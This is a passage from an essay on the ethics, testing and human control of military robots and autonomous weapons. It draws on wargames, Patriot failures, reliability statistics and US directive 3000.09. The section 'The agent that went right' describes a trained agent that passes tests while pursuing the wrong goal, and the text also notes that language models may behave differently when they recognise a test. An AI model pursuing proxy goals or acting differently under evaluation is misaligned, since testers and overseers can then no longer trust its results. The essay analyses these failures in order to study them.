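Operators of ground robots have usually had to stay much closer. Shay wrote that concrete and steel weakened the radio signal so much that an operator in a city had to be within a few dozen yards of the robot. Control through a high-orbit satellite added a delay of about half a second. A robot moving at a slow walk covers 18 inches in that time, enough to run into a bomb around a corner. Starlink's satellites orbit far lower, which lets Ukrainian crews work from further back.

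This objection rarely defeats Strawser's argument, because an operator in a shelter is usually much safer than a soldier on the road. But a commander who wants to know whether a robot reduces risk has to include the danger to the operator, the repair crew and anyone who lives beside the control station, as well as the danger avoided by the soldier who no longer rides in the vehicle.

### Whether wars become easier to start

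Leaders who expect few of their own soldiers to die may fight wars they would otherwise avoid. McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, thinks remote weapons appeal especially to democratic leaders, because their citizens are unwilling to die for aims that may not be worth the sacrifice. Kneram doubts that Americans are as averse to casualties as their politicians believe. He quotes the writer Ralph Peters, who held that Vietnam showed that Americans do not want their children's lives wasted, not that they refuse all losses.

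If Peters is right, the objection becomes more serious. A public that accepts casualties for a cause it believes in mainly restrains its leaders from wars it thinks are pointless, and robots would weaken that restraint. A defender of robots can answer that fear of casualties also prevents some justified wars, such as an intervention to stop a massacre. The dispute then depends on whether most of the additional wars would be just, which is very hard to predict.

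*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites studies in which American presidents, security officials and the public were all more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. Kneram quotes US officials who told Reuters that drone strikes were "increasingly the preferred option". This evidence does not prove the objection, because someone may prefer a drone for a mission that would have gone ahead anyway.

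Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, studied what happens once the machines are in use and an enemy shoots one down. He recruited 28 people with military experience, randomly assigned them to seven teams and gave each team the same fictional crisis. Dakastan, an American ally, has a territorial dispute with neighbouring Katunia. Katunian forces shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that the four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response for a senior commander.

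None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes. They proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and a show of force. All three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes, and two also decided to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. The mood differed too. A player on a drone team joked about where to bury the survivors, while an Army colonel on one of the other teams said, "The gloves are off." Still, most drone teams worried about looking weak if they did nothing, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected.

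Seven games is a very small sample. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams would have chosen strikes anyway, this exact split would have occurred by chance once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg relies more on the discussions than on the count, and he added a survey of 158 US military officers. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the enemy had shot down a drone than when it had shot down a crewed aircraft, even if the pilot survived and reached safety, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

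Real incidents fit this pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. Two incidents a month apart can differ in many ways, which is why it helps to run a controlled game.

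The experiments are limited evidence against the objection. All the players were Americans with military experience, and no opposing team answered their moves. More importantly, every game began with the aircraft already over Dakastan, so the results cannot show whether leaders would have sent a crewed aircraft there at all. Lin-Greenberg also reports a separate wargame, which suggests that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expect a mild response.

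He accepts that drones have both effects, and he paired an "escalation control effect" with a "moral hazard effect" in a talk that Vercesi (2026) reports in *The Remote Revolution*. Moral hazard is an economist's term for the extra risks people take when they do not bear the consequences. Suppose drones triple the number of armed incidents between two rivals and halve the chance that each incident becomes a war. The rivals would then have one and a half times as many wars. The wargames concern the chance that an incident escalates, while the objection is mainly about the number of incidents. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that the feared escalation has often not happened, but that drones have made military action more pervasive.

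Even if the objection is correct, I doubt it affects Strawser's duty once a war has begun. A commander who sends a soldier down a mined road instead of an available robot does not make any future government more cautious. The objection is better understood as a reason for parliaments to control when their governments may use these weapons.

### Killing without risk

Soldiers may lawfully kill enemy conscripts who have done nothing wrong. The legal scholar Paul Kahn traces this licence to mutual danger in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). Each soldier threatens the other, so each may act in self-defence. Library of Social Science's *War Between Corporate Subjects* (2015) similarly holds that "it is the willingness to die that creates the license to kill". Kahn argues that if one side can kill without putting any of its own people in danger, its soldiers are no longer defending themselves,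 and the usual justification for combat fails. He concludes that such a campaign must become a kind of policing, with different rules for opening fire and different institutions controlling the decision.

The change would matter in practice. The rules of war allow a drone crew to kill a sleeping enemy soldier, but police officers may generally use lethal force only against someone who poses an immediate threat, and they should arrest him if they can.

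An obvious reply is that Kahn's argument would also make much ordinary warfare immoral, since artillery crews have long killed people who could not hit back. Kahn's defenders could answer that both sides must be in danger, but not every soldier equally. On that reading, a Ukrainian gunner who fires a robot's weapon from a shelter is still permitted to kill, because her army is suffering heavy losses. Kahn's argument would apply only when one side as a whole is almost safe, as the United States was in its drone campaign in Pakistan.

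One can also reject the link between risk and the licence to kill. A police sniper who shoots a hostage-taker is in no danger, and the shot is justified because it protects somebody else. A drone operator could defend comrades or civilians in the same way. Protecting others seems a better account of why killing in war is ever justified, but it preserves part of Kahn's conclusion. An enemy soldier firing at an unoccupied robot threatens only a machine, so the operator needs some further reason to kill him. The operator may have one if, for instance, the robot is carrying ammunition that soldiers need to survive the night.

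### Who answers for an autonomous weapon

In all the cases so far, a person could have decided whether to fire. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that makes this decision itself. It deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

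Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyers about the danger. And if the system learns from experience, it may act in ways they could not predict or control. He compares them to parents, who are not responsible for what their grown children do.

The commander accepted a risk by using the weapon, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for existing weapons. It works less well the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander would then be punished for a choice she did not control.

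Sparrow argues that the machine itself cannot be punished, because punishment requires a being whose suffering can move us to sympathy. No foreseeable weapon meets this standard. A weapon that did would be a moral person, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would defeat the purpose of using machines.

He holds that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for the deaths in it, because killing without such a person treats the enemy like vermin. Using an autonomous weapon is therefore wrong if nobody can answer for what it does. His closest comparison is to child soldiers, who make real choices that their commanders do not fully control, yet are too young to carry the blame.

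Schieman, who discusses the argument in detail, grants that humans remain responsible in an obvious sense, because they released the machine. An officer who releases an unpredictable weapon near surrendering troops is reckless, and a court could punish her for that even though she did not pick the target. Sparrow's objection is stronger if the officer was careful and had good test results, but the weapon still committed an atrocity. But careful officers also kill people by accident with ordinary weapons, and Sparrow accepts that nobody may be to blame in those cases. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. The strength of his argument therefore depends on how predictable the weapon is, and a dependable one may leave only a small gap in responsibility.

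The Blog of the APA argues more firmly that the autonomous machines of the near future "inherit their goals from us" and can malfunction but cannot commit crimes. This is easy to accept for a system like Phalanx, which follows written rules, but harder to accept for software trained by reinforcement learning, because its developers did not choose its behaviour directly.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject Sparrow's emphasis on responsibility. They think the important question is whether the weapon redistributes risk fairly, and they argue that some autonomous weapons will. A civilian family near the target has good reason to care more about its chance of survival than about whether a court could convict somebody afterwards, though it may reasonably want both.

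Sparrow agrees that having a human approve every lethal decision would avoid the problem for a while, and legal rules on human judgement have a similar aim. But he expects the speed of combat and the jamming of radio links to push armies towards removing the human from the decision. He also notes that if a pilot approves a strike because a computer has labelled an aircraft hostile, and the label is wrong or even "deliberately" misleading, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame.

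### Whether robots could obey the laws of war better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who also ran experiments on deception by robots, thinks autonomous weapons could eventually behave more lawfully than human soldiers. A frightened soldier may fire at a figure in a doorway because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait until the figure raises a weapon, or even fires it, because only the machine is at risk. Arkin's proposed software would check each intended shot against the laws of war and block any that broke them.

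In *Robots in War*, Lin et al. similarly point out that robots would be free of the emotion and stress that lead some soldiers to commit atrocities, sometimes to avenge dead friends. Robots could also record abuses and report them to commanders, and soldiers who knew this might behave better.

When Shay wrote in 2010, Arkin's work was still a theoretical framework for systems that nobody had built. To establish Arkin's claim, developers would first have to show that the software can apply legal categories in real fighting. Recognising a man with a rifle is not enough to identify a combatant, because he might be a policeman or might be holding the rifle above his head to surrender. Shay notes that even people find such rules difficult to apply. The tests would have to include enemies who hide among civilians or pretend to surrender.

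Autonomous weapons should also be compared with remotely controlled robots. Arkin's frightened soldier is on the battlefield, but the operator of a remotely controlled robot is not, and she can wait at a doorway as long as an autonomous machine can. Remote control therefore provides most of the benefit of fearlessness without letting the machine decide whether to fire. An autonomous weapon has to do better than a calm remote operator, or be useful where jamming makes remote control impossible.

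Robots may also be less patient if an army can afford only a few of them, because a commander may then prefer settings that make them fire sooner. Some war crimes come from orders rather than panic, and soldiers can refuse orders. Kneram worries that a brutal government could use robots to terrorise a population with fewer human collaborators. Software that blocks unlawful shots offers no protection if the government ordering the crime also controls the software.

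Sparrow's later paper *Robots and Respect* gives Arkin's side some support, arguing that the case for autonomous targeting in certain restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted. Sparrow still thinks such targeting fails to respect the enemy's humanity, but he concedes that the strongest version of this objection requires us to see the robot itself as doing the killing. Someone who sees the robot as a commander's tool can resist that conclusion.

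### Which robots the objections cover

The worry about easier wars applies to all military robots, armed or not. The drone that Iran shot down was on a reconnaissance mission, and supply robots can let an army hold positions it would otherwise have to abandon. Attacks on operators are a problem wherever people steer or maintain the machines. Neither worry is much reason to keep people clearing mines by hand, and Sparrow finds it difficult to see what could be wrong with using robots for that work.

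Kahn's objection applies only to armed robots, because a robot that just carries the wounded doesn't need permission to kill. Armed robots also pose most of the danger to civilians, although an unarmed vehicle can still run someone over. Both problems arise even if a person fires every shot.

The responsibility gap arises only when a machine is autonomous in a task where people could die. The clearest example is choosing targets, which is also the task for which Arkin's claim needs proof. But Sparrow's argument covers any machine decision that might threaten human life, so it could also apply to an unarmed evacuation robot that chose, without asking an operator, which of two wounded soldiers to leave behind.

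## Reliability: what testing can show

The duty to send a machine that Strawser argues for applies only if the machine does the job as well as a person would, and Sparrow's responsibility gap is smaller for a weapon that behaves predictably. Both arguments depend on the machine's *reliability*, the probability that it does what it should under stated conditions. A figure such as "99 per cent reliable" means little without the route, the weather, the number of hours and whether there was jamming.

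Reliability is different from safety. A landmine that always detonates is reliable, but it kills farmers as well as soldiers. Both are different from whether software pursues the aim its users intended. A trained system can pursue the wrong goal every time, and nobody will notice as long as that goal produces the same results as the right one.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose testers send a robot on 300 supply runs and it completes them all. Its true failure rate might be zero, but it could also be 1 per cent. A robot with a 1 per cent failure rate has a 0.99 probability of completing each run, so its probability of completing all 300 is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. Statisticians conventionally use 95 per cent confidence, so they would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 per cent.

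For n runs without a failure, the bound is the failure rate p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is close to 3/n when n is large.

Ukraine's ground robots carried out about 25,000 missions in August 2026. A type of robot that had passed 300 tests without a fault could still fail 1 per cent of the time, which would mean about 250 failures in that month. An army that already loses many robots to enemy drones could probably accept that on supply runs, but it could not accept a gun that fired on its own side at the same rate. To reduce the upper bound on the failure rate to one in 100,000, testers would need 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

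The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 runs were 100 repetitions on each of three routes, and success depends mostly on the route, the testers have in effect run three trials. The bound for three trials without a failure is 63 per cent.

Even a very large number of trials covers only the conditions tested. Toh and Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, report in *The Business of Military AI* (2026) that autonomous drones from US start-ups proved error-prone in Ukraine and that fairly basic jamming defeated them. Successful tests on a range without jamming could not have predicted this. Preparing a machine for war is also harder than preparing it for bad weather, because an enemy looks for the conditions in which it fails.

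### Dhahran, 1991

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has both failed to engage an enemy missile and fired at friendly aircraft. A crew operates Patriot on the spot, so it is not a robot, but it follows written rules and can fire automatically. Investigators have described its failures in unusual detail.

When Patriot's radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the ballistic missile Iraq used in 1991, the computer predicts where the object will appear next. It then examines only the range gate, a small region around that point. The prediction depends on exact timing. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer converted the count with only 24 bits of precision. A tenth has no exact binary form, so each conversion lost a small fraction of a second, and the loss grew with the count.

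According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation for Congress, the timing error after one hour was 0.0034 seconds, which shifted the range gate by 7 metres. After 20 hours the shift was 137 metres, and the gate no longer contained the target. On 25 February 1991, the battery protecting Dhahran air base in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours, and its gate had shifted by 687 metres. The battery never engaged the incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

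Engineers had designed Patriot to shoot at aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to move after a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia it stayed put and faced missiles at five times the speed of sound. A thousand one-hour tests of the clock would have revealed nothing alarming and would have justified a correct upper bound of 0.3 per cent on failures within the first hour.

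The Army had a warning two weeks before the attack. On 11 February its Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The system lost its targets at a shift of 50 per cent, which by simple proportion would take 20 hours, but officials did not work this out. They assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later warned users about "very long run times" without defining the phrase. Switching the system off and on again, which took at most 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

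The Israelis had found the problem because they attached data recorders to their batteries. American commanders had recorders too, but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders could shut the batteries down.

### Two allied aircraft, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, nine enemy missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight successful interceptions and a probable ninth. In the same campaign, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. An interception record measures how often the system stops missiles, but gives little indication of how often it fires at something else.

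On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Several faults had coincided, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the known Iraqi threat, and the descending jet met them. The jet's transponder did not answer the battery's coded signal, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit display did not show. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started.

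The battery could also have tried a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used if someone had loaded it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the American military's finding that the crew had followed existing procedures.

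As a safeguard, commanders then kept launchers on standby while batteries stayed in automatic mode, which gave people time for a second look. In the next incident, electromagnetic interference created a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered batteries to bring their launchers to "ready". The officer only wanted to prepare, according to Hawley, an Army psychologist who had urged caution about the automatic mode in 1992 (*Patriot Wars*, 2017). But the first available launcher fired automatically once it was ready, and the missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

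These failures were rare relative to the number of opportunities. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties within reach of about 60 Patriot units, and the Board estimated that the possible observations of friendly aircraft numbered in the millions. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two shootdowns. To show that the rate was no higher than that, testers would need three million trials without an error, more than any test range could stage.

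Neither Dhahran nor the shootdowns involved deception. The Board cautions that there was often too little data to establish exact causes in 2003, but it knew that the identification system had also performed badly in many training exercises. It was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. In both 1991 and 2003, somebody had measured the weakness before it killed anyone, but the organisation did not act on the result in time.

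### Boats and aircraft in 2025 and 2026

Newer machines have failed in similarly ordinary ways. An autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy test off California in July 2025. While officials tried to fix the software, another autonomous boat rammed it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters verified videos of the collision and also reported that, a few weeks earlier, a boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it, leaving the captain in the water.

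A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. Careful testing of each part can miss such communication faults, because they appear only when the parts run together. The source was anonymous, however, and the Navy and the two manufacturers declined to comment.

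A year later, American forces were using both makes of boat. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that one helped sink a retired warship off Hawaii, and that three of the other make had struck an Iranian naval base earlier in July. The boats have evidently improved, but nobody outside the Navy can tell by how much without a count of failed runs.

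The YFQ-42A, a prototype for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president told Aviation Week that the autopilot was a new design. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* dates the aircraft's first flight to August 2025, so the fault surfaced after about eight months of flying.

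The prototype was flying again by 21 May with corrected software, four weeks before the Air Force awarded the June production contracts. Colonel Timothy Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the Air Force's choice to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". He has a point, since a test that destroys an empty aircraft and exposes a fault is useful. But a month is a short time to fly with the new software before starting production.

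Machines with long service records also break down. A Reaper drone lost power over the Middle East, and its crew flew it remotely for nearly 10 minutes before a forced landing. American forces then destroyed it (White, 2026, *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*).

### Why trained software is harder to check

GAO's investigators read the Patriot's program and identified the machine instructions that caused the clock error. They then checked the Army's correction by repeating the calculations. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI in national security, argues that such methods have worked reasonably well for conventional software but fail for neural networks, which have no written rules to inspect.

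Testers therefore have to try examples, and they can try only a tiny share of the possible ones. The number of possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has over 24,000 digits. Almost all of those images are meaningless noise, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test. With a written rule, an engineer can test just above and just below each threshold, such as the weight that sets off a landmine. A network may have no such obvious thresholds, and a change too small to see can alter its answer.

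Developers usually correct a network by training it more, which changes many values at once and can disturb behaviour that passed earlier tests. Strictly speaking, the 300 clean runs tested a different system from the corrected one. Corrections to programmed software can also disturb behaviour that passed earlier tests, but developers can often show that a change does not affect the rest of the program.

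Mathematical proof is possible for some small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved several properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 artificial neurons. The proofs guarantee those properties, but only for a narrow task with a few numerical inputs. Nobody can yet do the same for a large network that interprets camera images, partly because it is hard to define mathematically what a soldier looks like.

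### The agent that went right

A trained system can also pass every test while pursuing the wrong goal. In an experiment that CNAS describes, developers trained a software agent to cross obstacle courses in a video game and reach a coin. While it trained, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent reached it every time. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which during training had earned the same rewards as getting the coin.

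Ten thousand successful tests on the original courses would have put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.03 per cent, but that bound would have held only for courses with the coin on the right. The agent had no concept of a test or of deception, and it did nothing to hide that it was going right. More training on the same courses would only have made it better at going right.

A military robot could make the same mistake. Suppose developers train an evacuation robot in exercises where the casualty always lies beside a wrecked vehicle. The robot may learn to find wrecks rather than casualties. It would pass every such exercise, but in battle it might drive skilfully past a wounded soldier to reach an empty, wrecked truck.

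Testers who suspect the problem can easily expose it by moving the casualty. Thinking of it is harder, because the casualty's position may also coincide with a patch of colour, a type of ground or the end of the track. Testers can vary these features at random, but only the ones they have noticed. CNAS expects war to expose such hidden mistakes more often than civilian use does, since conditions change quickly and enemies try to disrupt the software. This is plausible, but it is a prediction rather than a measured result. Varied tests also help only if a system behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, which developers can no longer assume for language models.

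### How the Pentagon tests autonomous systems

The US military tests new systems in two main stages. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the system meets its specifications, usually in simulation first and then on a range. In operational testing, ordinary service members use it in conditions that resemble combat. Federal law requires operational tests before a major weapon goes into full-scale production. An independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees these tests and reports to Congress.

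The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons adds that an autonomous weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Developers must retest after changes, including those from machine learning. These requirements are sensible responses to the failures above. After Dhahran, for instance, the Army ran an endurance test to look for other faults that appear only after long use.

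The Pentagon has since reduced its capacity to test weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the independent testing office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. Toh and Ayoub write that the department has sharply cut back its testing of major weapons and its work on civilian harm. They also question whether it can get the data it needs from firms that treat their software as proprietary. Hegseth considers weapons buying "unacceptably slow". In its January 2026 AI strategy, which CNAS quotes, the department accepts some risk from imperfect software in exchange for speed.

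The armed services and manufacturers still run their own tests, and the Air Force reviewed the YFQ-42A crash jointly with the company that built the aircraft. The cuts mainly affect outside reviewers of this work. Helfrich's argument for taking risks early supports flying more tests, but not having fewer people examine the results.

### Limits that apply while the machine runs

Since tests cannot cover every situation, engineers also restrict what a machine can do in operation. Complicated software chooses the actions, while a small separate program checks them against fixed limits and takes control if the machine is about to break one. The US Air Force's F-16s have such a system, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up. Engineers designed it for pilots who had passed out or lost track of the ground,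 but a similar program can limit a neural network's actions.

A limiter can give a guarantee if its assumptions hold. Suppose a ground robot must stay inside a marked zone. It drives at 5 metres per second, the limiter takes 0.4 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the robot by 2.5 metres per second every second. The robot covers 2 metres before it starts braking and 5 metres while it brakes. If the limiter starts to react at least 7 metres from the boundary, the robot stays inside however badly its trained software behaves.

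On wet ground the brakes might slow the robot by only 1 metre per second every second. It would then need 14.5 metres to stop and would overshoot the boundary by 7.5 metres. The limiter also relies on the robot's position, so an enemy can defeat it with false satellite signals. Its data should also come from a source separate from the system it limits. If a limiter on the YFQ-42A had taken the aircraft's weight from the faulty autopilot, it would have made the same mistake.

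Limits work well for things that sensors can measure, such as speed, height, position or the direction of a gun. They help much less when a robot has the wrong goal, because it can pursue that goal, such as looking for wrecks, without leaving its zone. A simple program also cannot recognise surrender. A limiter that could would need its own trained network, which engineers would also have to verify. A limiter can keep an armed robot's gun pointing within an agreed arc, but a person or another system has to establish that someone in that arc is an enemy.

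## Human control when the machine acts alone

A tank crew whose radio fails can still see the road and decide whether to shoot, but nobody aboard an uncrewed vehicle can take over when its link fails. An enemy can therefore stop an undamaged vehicle by jamming the link. Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, much as later Fritz X bombs trailed a wire, but the cable limits their range and can snag or break. Without a cable, the army must either accept that the machine stops when it loses the link or let its software carry on.

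A shortage of people also pushes armies to let robots act alone. Ukraine's Third Army Corps can free large numbers of infantrymen only if each operator handles several robots. If each robot needed an operator's attention a tenth of the time, at unpredictable moments, one operator could in theory run ten, but two or more would need her at once about 26 per cent of the time. With five robots, the figure would be about 8 per cent. A robot that can't get her attention either stands still, perhaps in view of enemy drones, or acts without her.

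Speed also limits human control. A missile flying just above the sea at 300 metres per second will hit a ship 50 seconds after it appears 15 kilometres away. If several arrive together, the crew cannot examine each one, so navies let Phalanx guns fire without a separate human decision for every shot.

American planners apply this reasoning well beyond the defence of ships. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine from April 2026. In it, planners foresee a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warn that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.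 The doctrine and the official's reply can both be true if the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present. However, the official's claim fits Phalanx only if a gun that follows written rules does not count as AI.

The department is also reorganising itself around autonomy. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is still a plan, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, and officials have until October 2027 to prepare for it. The Army has ordered its staff to speed up several kinds of autonomous equipment, including weapons, for fiscal year 2028.

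These pressures are stronger in some situations than in others. Speed is a strong reason for autonomy on a ship under missile attack, but a weak one for a planned strike on a parked lorry, where any hurry comes from the attacker's own schedule. Jamming gives an army a reason to let a drone finish its attack alone, but the army could instead program the drone to abort when it loses contact.

### An attack drone loses its link

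Take a small attack drone, a pilot in a shelter and an enemy supply lorry a few kilometres away. The figures below are invented, but the sequence is the one that "last mile" software makes possible. People can decide at these points:

1. **Before launch.** The commander decides that lorries on this road are worth attacking and whether to switch on the software that can finish an attack alone. She can also set conditions, such as how long the drone may continue without a link and what it does if it loses sight of its target.
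2. **On the way.** The pilot steers by the camera and can turn back at any moment, for instance because he sees a bus behind the lorry.
3. **At the lock.** At 600 metres the pilot marks the lorry on his screen, having judged that it is a military one. The software starts to track it. While the link lasts, he can still cancel.
4. **After the strike.** The commander decides whether to send another drone, without any pictures of the final approach.

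The link drops just after the drone locks on to the lorry. At 20 metres per second, the drone needs another 30 seconds to reach it, and nobody can intervene in that time. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second would cover 45 metres, enough to get from a nearby house to the lorry. If the driver climbs out with his hands up, the drone keeps coming. The conditions the commander set before launch still apply, so the drone may break off if the lorry disappears behind a building, but they cover only events that somebody foresaw.

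Now suppose the link drops before the pilot has marked anything, and the software searches the road for whatever looks like a lorry. The equipment and the jamming are the same as before, but no person has chosen the vehicle that the drone hits. Salespeople can describe both versions as terminal guidance, so a buyer has to ask whether the drone locks onto its target before or after the link drops.

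### Human judgment in the American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets out US policy on these weapons. Its central rule is that they must be designed to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains that the rule calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. The rule does not require a person to approve each shot.

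Under the directive, a weapon is *semi-autonomous* if it engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, even if it then homes in on them by itself. The drone that locked on before losing its link is semi-autonomous. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group but a model of tank does not, so a drone that looks for any lorry is an autonomous weapon.

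Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them before they enter service. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get input from an operator before continuing. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including supervised guns that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming missiles, and similar guns that defend uncrewed vehicles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

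The directive does not cover unarmed machines, so an evacuation robot that chose which of two wounded soldiers to leave behind would not need approval under it.

The department has never defined how much judgment is "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association both consider the 2023 revision a missed opportunity to do so. CNAS (2023) notes that the phrase about appropriate judgment has been central to the American position at the United Nations, so changing it would have been a significant step. There is a reasonable case for leaving the level open, since a gun that shoots down missiles needs less supervision than an armed robot on a village street, but doing so also makes the rule difficult to break.

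### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments that want a treaty prefer a different phrase, "meaningful human control". The British organisation Article 36 introduced it in 2013. Article 36 started from the ideas that nobody should use a weapon that applies force without any human control, and that someone who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him does not really control the weapon.

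There is no agreed definition of meaningful human control. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology. They also say that the user must have accurate information about the weapon, the place and the intended result, that a person must be able to act in time, and that somebody must be accountable afterwards.

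The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A drone that cannot detect surrender fails this condition if the commander would spare a driver who surrenders. The *tracing* condition requires that the result can be traced to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for it. A weapon that met the tracing condition would mostly close Sparrow's responsibility gap.

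The American phrase, which calls for human judgment, overlaps with its rival, which calls for human control, because limits on time and area give a commander some control over what happens after launch. They differ mainly over when the human has to contribute. A commander can exercise all her judgment before launch, but on most accounts her control also depends on what she can know or change between launch and impact.

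### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No new text appears to be public, so the 2023 wording is the latest that outsiders can confirm, although a revised version may exist.

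The memorandum hints at what a revision might stress. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and never uses the phrase "human judgment". It requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Read literally, this is stricter than the directive in one respect, because nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its link. The drafters probably did not intend to forbid such drones. They were at least as concerned about software suppliers, and the memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on.

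### A locked target, a swarm and a queue of approvals

Under the directive, the drone that locks on to its lorry before the link fails is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, because a pilot chose the target. Whether the pilot has meaningful control is harder to assess, because nobody can intervene for 30 seconds. But nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and few people would conclude that gunners have no control over their fire. The answer depends on how much can change between the decision and the impact, which is very little in half a minute on an empty road but a great deal in ten minutes in a town.

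A commander controls a swarm mainly by limiting where and for how long it can attack. Suppose she releases 40 drones into a rectangle of 4 by 5 kilometres and lets them attack any armoured vehicle they find there within a set time. She has chosen a class of targets but not the individual vehicles, so the swarm is an autonomous weapon and both rounds of approval apply. It could pass them, since she has exercised judgment about the place, the period and the kind of target.

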